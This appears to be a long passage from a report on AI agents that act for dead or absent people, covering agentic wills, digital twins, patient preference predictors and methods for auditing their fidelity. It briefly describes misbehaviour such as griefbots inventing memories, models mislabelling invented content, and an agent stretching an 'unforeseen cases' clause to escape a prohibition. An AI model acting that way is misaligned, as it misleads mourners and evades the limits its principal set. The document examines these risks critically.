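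Su and colleagues suggest asking the person about concrete trade-offs they have faced that resemble the decisions the agent will have to make. This is plausible but unproven. The researchers partly tried this with fixed follow-up questions, including one about a forced compromise, but the questions didn't improve the predictions.

Keeping different kinds of answers separate also helps. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's survey answers into background (who she is and what she believes), decision procedure (how she reasons) and evaluation (what she values). An agent with a record sorted this way could correct the grandmother's mistake about who built the house without changing her values.

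### Asking early instead of inferring later

Since a stated choice outranks a predicted one, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that developers should put as much effort into helping people state their choices as into predicting them. Making a predictor accurate enough might take more work than getting more people to complete directives. Software can explain a treatment in simpler language, simulate future states of health, point out conflicting answers and store the result where a hospital will find it. A predictor could also help by showing its guess to the patient while she can still change it or accept it as her own decision.

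Such efforts have had mixed results. Many care-planning programmes have had low uptake and prompted little reflection, and a review of American apps found them limited in quality and scope. Software can also nudge people towards particular answers.

Murali and colleagues draw a different lesson from changing preferences. They would rely less on documents and prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes. That is good advice for a patient who may still be able to speak, or whose family knows her well. It helps much less if she wants an agent to act after her death, when nobody can ask her again. The case for recording choices early is therefore stronger for agentic wills than for hospital care.

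### The Afterlife Interviewer

Hu and Long built a tool of this kind for agentic wills. Visitors to their website can talk with the Afterlife Interviewer, a language-model system with three parts, over as many sessions as they like. The planner keeps a list of topics and subtopics and, after each answer, chooses the line of questioning likely to reveal most. It adds a subtopic if an answer raises something the designers hadn't thought of. The note-taker condenses the answers into structured notes. The interviewer words the next question, using the plan, the notes and the tone of the conversation.

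The underlying system simulates how a conversation might continue before it chooses a question. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) tried it on 70 experts in seven professions and found that it drew out relevant new insights. The result is encouraging about how much such interviews can draw out, but it doesn't show that an agent could later act on the answers.

For wills, Hu and Long replaced the system's topics with six groups of clauses.

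| Clause | What the person has to settle |
|---|---|
| Speech and pronouns | Whom may the agent talk to, and may it say "I"? |
| Funds | What may it spend money on? |
| Beneficiaries | Who may benefit, and whom must it never deal with? |
| Memory | What should it keep, and what should it delete? |
| Termination | What brings it to an end? |
| Future models | How far may its behaviour change when a newer model takes over? |

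The planner follows up on conflicts between clauses that a conventional form would accept. For example, one person might want the agent to stay silent but also to console their mother, and another might deny it any money but assign it duties that require spending.

Participants can then test the will in a simulation, where they talk to their own agent as if they had died. They watch it handle a grieving relative, an impersonator and a request that nobody foresaw. The next interview covers the clauses that failed. Participants sign every revision, and the system keeps each version.

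In the design, the signed instructions, values, permissions and prohibitions form a core will that becomes unchangeable at death. The agent stores what it learns afterwards in a separate memory, so it can improve without changing the will. However, a rehearsal shows only how today's model interprets the clauses, and the will is supposed to outlast that model.

Hu and Long report four early observations but don't say how many people took part, so the observations are best read as examples of what people ask for. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the unflattering ones. Another, from a Chinese family that venerates its ancestors, wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren each year at Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival, and to fund itself with cryptocurrency that they would send as offerings. Some Buddhist participants were torn between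 letting go, as their doctrine teaches, and having an agent do good deeds in their name through future lives. A Christian participant asked whether an agent that kept making amends for old wrongs could change the judgment that awaited the participant.

Few of these wishes would fit on a standard form, which supports using an interview. But the website is presented as a service for setting up afterlife agents, so people using it may invent work for an agent they would never otherwise have wanted. Nobody has activated any of the wills, so there is no evidence yet about how well the clauses work in practice.

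### Fifteen people train a proxy

Medical planning provides better evidence about rehearsal. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train an AI agent to decide about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) on their behalf. The researchers simulated the training by putting each participant's latest answers into a prompt for GPT-4o.

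Participants first picked the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost. They then went through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life when relatives disagree. In each, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it. They could give the agent feedback and change their preferences between rounds.

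Nine of the 15 people revised at least one preference. The activities they valued stayed mostly the same, while their goals and trade-offs changed more. One woman lowered both trade-off ratings from 5 to 1 after considering a scenario about prolonged dependency and a nursing home, because she now saw CPR as a burdensome way of prolonging life.

A one-off form would have recorded the first answers, which most of these people partly abandoned within a single workshop. Some of the edits were attempts to steer the agent rather than real changes of mind, and nobody checked months later whether the new answers had lasted. Still, people seem to work out what they want partly by considering specific cases, and on a form they have to state their conclusions before they have done so. Putting a few cases before the signature line would be an easy improvement.

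The study's headline figure is that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. In nine of those, the participant had just chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's recommendation. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's first choice in only 56 of the 75 decisions, or 75%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, so information about the individuals seems to have added very little.

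In the nine reversals, the agent may have expressed participants' views better than they had themselves. One woman said that it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". But participants may also have deferred to a fluent explanation. Once a person is gone, no one can tell from their final answer alone which of these happened. A tool should therefore keep the answer the person gave before seeing the recommendation, along with the later answer and their reason for changing it.

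A person's reasons also matter when nothing changes. One participant, whose husband had died, chose CPR in most scenarios although she knew it often fails. She wanted her children to feel that somebody had tried. An agent that had only her choices might assume she wanted to live as long as possible, and keep her on a ventilator for months while her children watched.

### From a vague wish to a specification

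Suppose a retired teacher, Marta, wants an agent to "help my grandchildren with their education" after she dies. An interview about money, limits and worries turns this wish into five clauses.

| Type | Clause | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Spend up to £8,000 a year on each grandchild's fees and books | Her savings can bear it |
| Prohibition | Pay only schools, colleges and booksellers | Her son gambled away money meant for his children |
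| First priority | No grandchild should have to leave a course for lack of money | She had to leave university herself |
| Second priority | Give each grandchild about the same in total | Her parents had a favourite |
| Unforeseen cases | If no clause applies, spend nothing and ask her daughter Ana | Ana knows the children |

Software engineers already have methods for testing rules like these. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into checkable rules about what the system allows, requires or forbids. *AgenTest* (2026) tests such rules in simulated conversations, each with a starting situation (Given), a request (When) and the behaviour the rule requires (Then). Code can check payments against the list of approved payees, but deciding whether the totals are "about the same" takes judgment, which *AgenTest* would leave to a language model.

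Marta's first rehearsal might involve her grandson Leo, who is in his second year and whose fees the agent has paid. Leo writes that he will be evicted and have to leave his course unless someone pays £1,500 in rent. The agent must pay under the first priority, but must not pay under the prohibition, because a landlord is not a school, a college or a bookseller.

If prohibitions outrank priorities, the agent obeys the specification and Leo drops out, which is what Marta most wanted to prevent. The clause for unforeseen cases doesn't help, because the prohibition plainly applies. The agent shouldn't stretch that clause to cover Leo either, because if it could call any awkward case unforeseen, no prohibition would really bind it.

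While Marta is alive, she can fix this easily. She banned other payments to keep money away from her son, and paying rent straight to a landlord does that too. She therefore lets the agent pay a landlord up to £2,000 a year for a grandchild enrolled on a course. In the next rehearsal, someone posing as Leo sends a forged lease and the agent pays, so she adds that Ana must confirm the request first. Every fix can open a new gap, so it makes sense to test again after each revision. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that her confidence in her agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it.

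The finished clauses then need to be stored where the agent will read them. *Nurture-First Agent Development* (2026) explains that agents built on frameworks such as OpenClaw start every session by loading a few files that cover the agent's persona, its rules, its user and a summary of its memory. These files take up space in every conversation, so the paper recommends limiting them to principles and pointers and keeping the detail elsewhere. Following that advice, Marta's rules would go in the file that the agent always reads, and her interview would go in one that it may rarely open. Her reason for the prohibition should go next to the rule, because she may no longer be there to explain it when the next landlord's letter arrives.

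## How well a model can predict one person's choices

If Marta's agent receives a request that none of her clauses covers, and Ana, whom it should ask, has died too, the agent has to predict what Marta would have decided. Researchers have tested predictions like this on living people, who can say whether the prediction was right. The predictor is right about a third of the time in some studies and nearly always in others, and much of that difference comes from how researchers score the predictions.

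### How to score a prediction

*Raw accuracy* is the share of a person's answers that the predictor gets right. When the answers lie on a scale, researchers often give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) ÷ (length of the scale)

If Marta would have marked 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the error is one-sixth of the scale's range, so the model scores 0.83.

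*Relative accuracy* adjusts a model's score because people don't always repeat their own answers. If Marta gave the same answer to 80% of questions when asked twice, and the model matched 72% of her answers, its relative accuracy would be 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. The adjustment is fair because Marta's inconsistency isn't an error by the model, but a model with a score of 90% still matched only 72% of her answers.

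*Correlation across people* measures how well the model distinguishes between people. For a single question, it shows whether the model predicted higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between predicted and actual answers, and 0 means no linear relationship.

A predictor can do well on the first two measures while knowing nothing about anyone. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 80 would refuse a ventilator, and a program that answers "refuse" every time. Its raw accuracy is 80%. If the patients repeat their own answers 90% of the time, its relative accuracy is 89%. Yet it is wrong about all 20 patients who want the ventilator, and it can't show any correlation because its answer never varies. A statistic called Cohen's kappa exposes the problem:

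kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For this program the actual and the expected agreement are both 80%, so its kappa is 0.

In a Michigan emergency department, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*) asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked each patient's companion to predict the answer. The companions were right 96% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Since 195 of the patients wanted the drug, predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The companions identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

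Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading here because it falls whenever nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer an alternative statistic, which is 0.96. The 96% is more useful for estimating how often a hospital's patients would get the treatment they would have chosen, while kappa is closer to measuring whether the companions could recognise an unusual patient. Five unusual patients are too few to settle whether they could.

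### What digital twins get right

Researchers build a *digital twin* by giving a language model data about one person and having it answer questions as that person. Park and colleagues made the idea popular in 2024 with two-hour interviews of Americans, which *Synthetic Personalities* describes. Their headline result was 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this is a relative accuracy.

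Both sides in the debate over patient preference predictors have misread that number. Earp and colleagues write that the model's accuracy, about 85%, approaches people's own consistency after two weeks. The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani, a critic of P4, treats a figure of 84% from the same study as the share of preferences the model inferred correctly. But the figure is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency, so the share of correct answers must be lower. For example, digital twins in Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 people, had a raw accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

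Peng and colleagues invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, which had taken nearly two and a half hours to answer. The researchers compared these twins with versions given less information about the person or none.

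| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Even random answers score 0.629 because near misses earn credit. Using the full record, which includes hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money, raised the score by 0.002 over using only facts such as age, religion and income, and that difference could be due to chance. The full record did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people's answers.

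Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. A model given their full records predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

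This sort of improvement is less useful to Marta's agent, which has to decide whether Marta would say yes, than to a market researcher who wants to know which customers are more interested.

If the model's answers are all too high by the same amount, researchers can correct them using real people's answers to the same question. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tried this on personality tests. The correction largely removed the average error but barely improved the model's ability to tell people apart on individual questions.

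### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which twins distort the people they are meant to represent. The first two, insufficient individuation and stereotyping, can be seen by measuring the distance between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a twin's answers were 0.252 away from those of its own human, but only 0.175 away from those of a model with no personal data and 0.132 away from those of a model with only the demographic facts. A twin of Marta would therefore probably resemble a typical retired teacher of her age, income and religion more than it resembled Marta.

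Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious habits, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins expressed more trust in other people than the people they modeled did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less concern about algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising. The fifth is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins' answers reflected facts the people they modeled didn't know and avoided mistakes those people made.

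Zhang and Ma found similar results with other models. Across 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random. The models also overestimated low answers and underestimated high ones.

One of their tasks shows how this could matter in a hospital. In a well-known hypothetical choice about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, because causing harm by acting feels worse to them than allowing harm by doing nothing. The five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. As proxies, these models would have accepted the vaccine for most of the people who would have refused it, which may be the more sensible choice but is not an accurate prediction of what those people would choose.

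Earlier studies looked more encouraging partly because of what they measured. Park and colleagues calculated correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. A high correlation across questions is much easier to achieve. If almost everyone rates honesty above fame, a model can reproduce that ordering for Marta without knowing anything about her. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds, and the correlations across questions were consistently higher.

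Familiar test questions can also inflate the results. Psychologists have documented many times that people tend to keep a preselected option. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment, which was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new one.

More capable models may not improve predictions much by themselves. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results, a correlation of 0.232, with the older GPT-4.1. The contents of the record seem to matter more. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, a model given only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as one given the full record. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that most of their model's errors came from information missing from the interviews.

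### How well relatives do

Medical predictors are usually compared with human surrogates, whose accuracy researchers commonly put at 68%. That figure comes from a 2006 systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), the review combined 16 studies, which covered 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Patients who could still speak for themselves said what they would want, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

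Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a rule that ignores who the patient is. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over the rule on average. Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

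Results vary widely, however, and some studies found surrogates much less accurate. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies involving dementia and found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of these studies, surrogates averaged 39%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care. Prince and colleagues say that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That seems too harsh if chance means a coin toss, but it is about right to say that surrogates are no more reliable than Shalowitz and colleagues' rule.

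A lower accuracy figure may also reflect a harder test. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over to predict how important their partners would find 11 aspects of dying, such as being free of pain. They matched their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for an average of 5.1 aspects, or 46%. When the researchers counted only whether the partner thought each aspect was important or unimportant, the average was 8.6, or 78%.

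The Swiss partners correctly answered an average of about 1.9 of three questions about medical treatment, or 63%. One of the questions was whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery. Since 94.6% of the sample said they would, answering "forgo" for everyone would have been right more often than the partners were, as they scored no higher than 81% on any question. More than 80% of the partners thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

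Spouses can predict each other's choices less accurately than if they had assumed their partner agreed with them. *Attitudes toward posthumous assisted reproduction in China* asked 216 couples what should happen to their stored reproductive material if one of them died: destruction, donation to research, or use by the survivor to have a child. Husbands predicted their wives' answers correctly 57.9% of the time, and wives predicted their husbands' correctly 61.1% of the time. The couples' own answers agreed 65.3% of the time, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had given their own preference as their prediction.

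Even so, kappa was 0.338 for the husbands and 0.408 for the wives, well above the 0.18 for the Michigan companions who were right 96% of the time. The spouses knew more about each other than the companions did, but they faced a question on which people disagree.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand improves predictions. The review that reported the 68% figure found that discussing the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy. But a 1998 study of 300 pairs, included in Clayton and colleagues' review, found better predictions where patients had discussed end-of-life care in detail. The detail may matter, or pairs who talk in detail may also know each other better in other ways.

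### Predicting medical choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025) describes the first working patient preference predictor that uses machine learning, built by Starke, Jox and colleagues. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second added the kind of information found in medical records, and a third also included information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than their partners did, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

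That result should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the majority answer. In an earlier analysis of the same Swiss survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), 65.2% of 1,469 respondents wanted resuscitation. Predicting yes for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time, roughly five points below the best predictor. The two samples differ somewhat, so the exact gap is uncertain. A five-point gain would still be useful across a whole country, but it falls far short of knowing what an individual wants.

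The comparison with partners may also overstate the model's advantage. In Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, two podcast hosts discussing the study put the partners' accuracy at around 58% and recall that many partners answered "I don't know". If those answers counted as errors, part of the model's lead comes from always giving an answer. A surrogate who admits uncertainty can ask a sister or a family doctor, which may be better than a confident guess. The hosts also recall that basic facts such as age and sex predicted people's choices better than their stated values did.

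An accurate prediction may also reproduce a misunderstanding. Only 9.3% of the respondents in the 2023 analysis knew that a 70-year-old in Switzerland is very unlikely to survive resuscitation outside a hospital. After adjusting for other differences, Meier and colleagues found that those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. A predictor trained on such a survey learns the preferences of mostly misinformed people. It could predict the survey answers perfectly and still lead to the wrong treatment for many patients under the reflective standard, which is based on what a patient would choose if she knew the facts.

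Thiha and colleagues reported a much higher figure in August 2026, from 12 patient–surrogate pairs. Their model was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates alone and 61.7% for surrogates with the model's help. These percentages match 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, or five decisions per pair. If the 60 decisions were independent, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 89%. The real uncertainty is greater because each patient made several of the decisions, so they are not independent.

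The model predicted 16 more of the 60 decisions correctly than unaided surrogates did, a gap that luck alone is unlikely to explain. The benefit of giving surrogates the model is much less certain, because it comes to only four decisions and a single family could account for all of them. If this small effect is real, surrogates mostly kept to their own judgment even though the model was right more often, so accurate software may change few decisions.

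An agent's score also needs to be compared with what the most common answers would have scored. In Sim and colleagues' CPR study, those answers would have done nearly as well as the agent.

### Learning from a person's past decisions

A predictor can also learn from a person's choices in similar cases. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to some questions and had it predict the answers to others. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, says the data were synthetic but derived from real choices about cancer care. Each of 50 simulated patients answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, effects on health, and cost.

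GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. When the researchers varied the number of examples, its accuracy was 53% with five, barely better than a coin toss, and 64% with ten. Further examples helped little. The model did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, which is also when a family would be least likely to need it.

Ordinary statistical methods may predict one person's choices better than a language model does. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested both on moral dilemmas about which patient should receive a transplant. Giving language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network, fitted separately for each person to the same 20 decisions, reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The 20 decisions therefore contained information about the person's preferences that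 the language models failed to use.

This suggests that an agent like Marta's could divide the work between two models. A small model fitted to the dilemmas she worked through could estimate how she trades money against fairness, and a language model could read the letter and identify what is at stake. The small model only works if the new decision involves the same considerations as the dilemmas. If Marta never had to choose between two grandchildren, no method can infer from her answers how she would have chosen.

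### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better technology would not fix the personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on a patient's emails, messages and other records. To work, the model has to predict the patient's choice accurately and base that prediction on the patient's own values.

She argues that if the records contain evidence about the decision, doctors and relatives would do better to look at that evidence directly. Fine-tuning discards the date of a message, whom it was for and whether it was a joke. If the records contain no such evidence, the model still produces an answer from patterns in its general training data. It is then a population-level predictor, though it looks like a personal one and may even sound like the patient.

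The main example is Alice, who is unconscious and paralysed after a car crash. In one version, Alice messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than living like this, so her family only needs to find that message. In another, she had belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support for most of her life. Her messages often repeat its teaching, but she recently told a friend she had doubts, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A fine-tuned model would tend to repeat the view that appears most often, which may no longer be hers.

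Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the records and show the family what the patient said for and against the treatment, with dates and sources. She accepts that this could expose secrets, such as an affair. She also accepts that mixed evidence would leave the family without a clear answer, but she regards that as a strength because they would see how uncertain the evidence is.

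The digital-twin studies support much of her argument about missing evidence. Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person made it barely more accurate than giving it a few demographic facts, so a "personalised" model's predictions can easily be demographic stereotypes. A simple test is to remove the records and ask the model again. If the answer is the same, there is no sign that the records made a difference.

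Calling a population estimate "unhelpful" is too strong if the aim is accuracy, because Shalowitz and colleagues' rule used no personal information and was as accurate as the surrogates. Such an estimate can be useful when the family has nothing better, provided everyone knows it is a population estimate. Marchegiani would object that it isn't based on the patient's own values, but that concerns autonomy and doesn't make the estimate less likely to be right.

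A predictor may still be useful when there is good evidence of what a person would choose, because some evidence is informative only when many pieces are combined, and people are not good at doing this unaided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, none of the 20 past decisions stated what the person would choose in the next one, but together they allowed a model to predict it fairly well. A retriever would give the family those decisions and leave them to work out the pattern.

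Marchegiani could reply that diaries and emails are very different from 20 tidy dilemmas, and for most patients she would be right. P4's developers seem to be moving towards tidier data. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that learns a person's priorities through structured scenarios. This should give the predictor more useful information, but only about people who take part while they can. Those people could also complete an advance directive.

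No one has shown that reading the quotations would lead families to better decisions. Relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes with the patient often predicted no better than others. Retrieval still seems the better starting point, because relatives can question a dated message in a way they can't question a bare prediction. A model could then add an estimate, listing the messages it relied on and stating separately what similar people tend to want. Most of Marchegiani's objections to fine-tuning would not apply to that design.

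### Predictions beyond the record

When the record doesn't cover a subject, an agent's errors are unlikely to be random. The distortions suggest that it will drift towards the answer the underlying model would give for anyone of the same age and background. An agent with the grandmother's medical questionnaires but nothing about her property would probably favour selling the house, trust the buyer and accept a sensible financial argument. It would probably underestimate the influence of a grudge, a superstition or stubbornness.

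Such predictions may be especially unreliable for inheritance. Peng and colleagues' digital twins distinguished less accurately between people when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and they seemed to tend towards that answer. People sometimes want to cut off a son or favour one grandchild. A model that predicts generosity and equal shares for everyone will be right about most families, but wrong about those in which the principal's wishes differ most from the norm.

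Old records add another kind of error. Suppose a model predicts yes-or-no choices with 80% accuracy at the time of the last record, and 30% of those choices later change, roughly the share that Prince and colleagues cite for end-of-life care. If the changes are unrelated to the model's errors, it will be right about 80% of the choices that stayed the same and 20% of those that flipped:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

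If preferences mostly fluctuate around a stable point, as Murali and colleagues' review suggests, this loss may mostly appear within months and then level off rather than grow every year. The average also hides people like Alice, whose views had changed for good.

Telling the model the date is unlikely to solve the problem. Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers at different points in the COVID-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the dates and events in their instructions, but this information did not consistently make their predictions more accurate.

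A dead principal's views may have changed between her last record and her death, but they can't change after that. However, as time passes, the agent's decisions move further from anything she considered. Marta's limit of £8,000 a year may not cover a term's fees in 2050, and her great-grandchildren may study in ways that involve no school, college or bookseller. The agent then has to predict her view of a situation she never knew, and she can't say whether it was right. An owner who is only out of contact can tell the agent when she returns, but until then her views may keep changing while it works from the same old record.

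## Checking fidelity when the person cannot be asked

Suppose Marta's agent refuses to pay £3,000 for a great-grandson's sailing course. Only Marta could say whether she would have refused too. Her clauses and interview cover other questions, and the agent has already read them, so its agreement with them is weak evidence of what she would have decided here. A new question like this has no *ground truth*, meaning no independently known right answer to compare with the agent's.

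Auditors can measure how often the agent's decisions match Marta's only while she is alive to consider the same cases. After her death, they can only assess how well the evidence supports the agent's real decisions.

### Tests while the person is available

The most direct test uses *sealed held-out decisions*. Marta decides a set of cases, and someone other than the agent's builder keeps her answers sealed. The agent decides the same cases from its ordinary records, and the auditor then opens her answers and counts the matches. Marta has to answer before she sees the agent's choices, because participants in Sim and colleagues' study sometimes dropped their own choice after reading the agent's.

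The number of cases depends on how precise the result needs to be. To estimate a rate of agreement *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

An auditor who expects about 90% agreement and wants to confirm it to within five percentage points needs roughly 140 decisions (3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025). An agent that matched 126 of the 140 would have a true agreement rate of about 85% to 95%.

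| Expected agreement | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 decisions | 139 | 865 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |

Covering 140 scenarios is a lot to ask of anyone. Sim and colleagues' workshop covered five per person, so 140 would take 28 workshops. But testing an agent on just a handful of cases is nearly useless, because an agent that is right 55% of the time will get five out of five about once in twenty attempts.

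The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the agent will face. If all 140 cases are variations on a question about school fees, they are closer to one case than to 140 independent ones. The average can also hide the most important mistakes. If ten of the 140 cases involve large, irreversible payments, the agent could get all ten wrong and still score 93%.

A sealed set becomes a less reliable test each time the builder uses it. If the builder sees a score of 82%, changes the prompt and tries again until the score reaches 90%, some of the improvement is luck with those particular cases. Each serious revision therefore needs fresh cases. It would be sensible to leave a batch unopened when Marta dies so that an auditor can use it to test any model that replaces the current one.

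Test cases drawn at random tend to resemble the agent's records, so they make the agent look more accurate than it would be on new subjects. A test in an *unfamiliar domain* removes a whole subject from the records. The builder might delete everything Marta said about money, keep her views on family, health and religion, and have the agent predict her financial choices. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, and a model with no information about her also scores 65%. That result would give no evidence that the agent can apply her values to a new subject. The test can expose poor extrapolation to subjects the auditor thought of, but not to ones nobody foresaw, such as a form of schooling that hasn't been invented yet.

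The agent should also *abstain*, meaning decline to answer and refer the question to someone else, when it lacks evidence. To test this, an auditor can ask a question that a single email settles, once with the email in the records and once without it. The agent should answer the first time and abstain the second. The auditor needs to report both how often the agent answers without evidence and how often it abstains despite having it, because an agent that always abstained would do perfectly on half the test. Abstaining also makes the sealed test longer. If the agent answers only 70% of cases, Marta must decide about 200 to produce 140 that the auditor can score, and the result doesn't cover the other 60.

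An agent can pass this test and still be overconfident when its evidence is old or misleading. The test is still worth running on griefbots, because Manning and colleagues noticed that people often asked the bots for details about the dead person that they themselves had forgotten or never learned. The bots had only a short description to work from, so "I don't know" would often have been the faithful answer.

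People can also talk to their own replicas. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) describes how Nieto McAvoy and her fellow researchers tried this with digital versions of themselves. A person testing her own replica can recognise an invented memory immediately, which a mourner often can't. But she will find only the errors she thinks to look for, and she may like a fluent answer that she would not have given.

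None of this is possible when relatives build a replica after the death. Checking is easier when the absence is temporary. Once the owner is back in contact, she can make her own decision on each case the agent handled, before seeing what it did. This gives the auditor held-out decisions on real cases.

### Checks after the person has gone

Four kinds of check remain possible without the principal.

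| Check | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Source grounding | Invented facts and misquotations | Relevant records that the agent left out; changes of mind that nobody recorded |
| Labels for quoted, inferred and invented content | Which parts of an answer rest on evidence | A wrong inference with the right label |
| Tamper-evident log | Later changes to the history | An unfaithful answer, accurately logged; anything the agent never logged |
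| Review by people who knew the person | Facts and wording that clash with their memories | Errors about things they never knew; errors they share with the agent |

In source grounding, the agent attaches to each claim the passage it relied on. A reviewer checks that the passage exists, that it supports the claim and that Marta wrote it. If the agent cites her rule about paying "only schools, colleges and booksellers", the reviewer can see that the refusal depends on whether a sailing school counts as a school. But the citation would not reveal a letter in which Marta regretted never having learned to sail, so the reviewer also has to search the archive independently.

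Jenny Kidd and Eva Nieto McAvoy, who study the digital afterlife industry, told the magazine Dazed that bots that write new replies fabricate responses "not grounded in their actual thoughts, values, or intentions". This criticism seems too broad for a bot that cites its sources, but fair for one that has only a paragraph describing the person.

Labels make the same information visible during the conversation. If the Chinese grandmother had left a voice message complaining that her granddaughter never dressed warmly, a labelled reply to the photograph could have marked that complaint as quoted, "I expect I told you to wear your scarf" as inferred, and the scarf round the grandmother's neck as invented. However, a model that makes up a memory can also mislabel it. Ordinary software can verify a quotation by searching the archive for the exact words, and a cautious system would treat any claim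 without a supporting passage as invented.

Some labels are much coarser. *Afterglow* (2026), a prototype memorial for dead pets, added a permanent "(AI)" tag to two characters' names and a notice about generated content between rounds of roundtables with 20 people. Such a tag reminds users that software is talking, but it doesn't show which memories are true. Users may also disregard a clear label, as some of Manning and colleagues' participants did when they addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa".

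A *tamper-evident log* makes later editing visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. The system calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n − 1) + entry(n))

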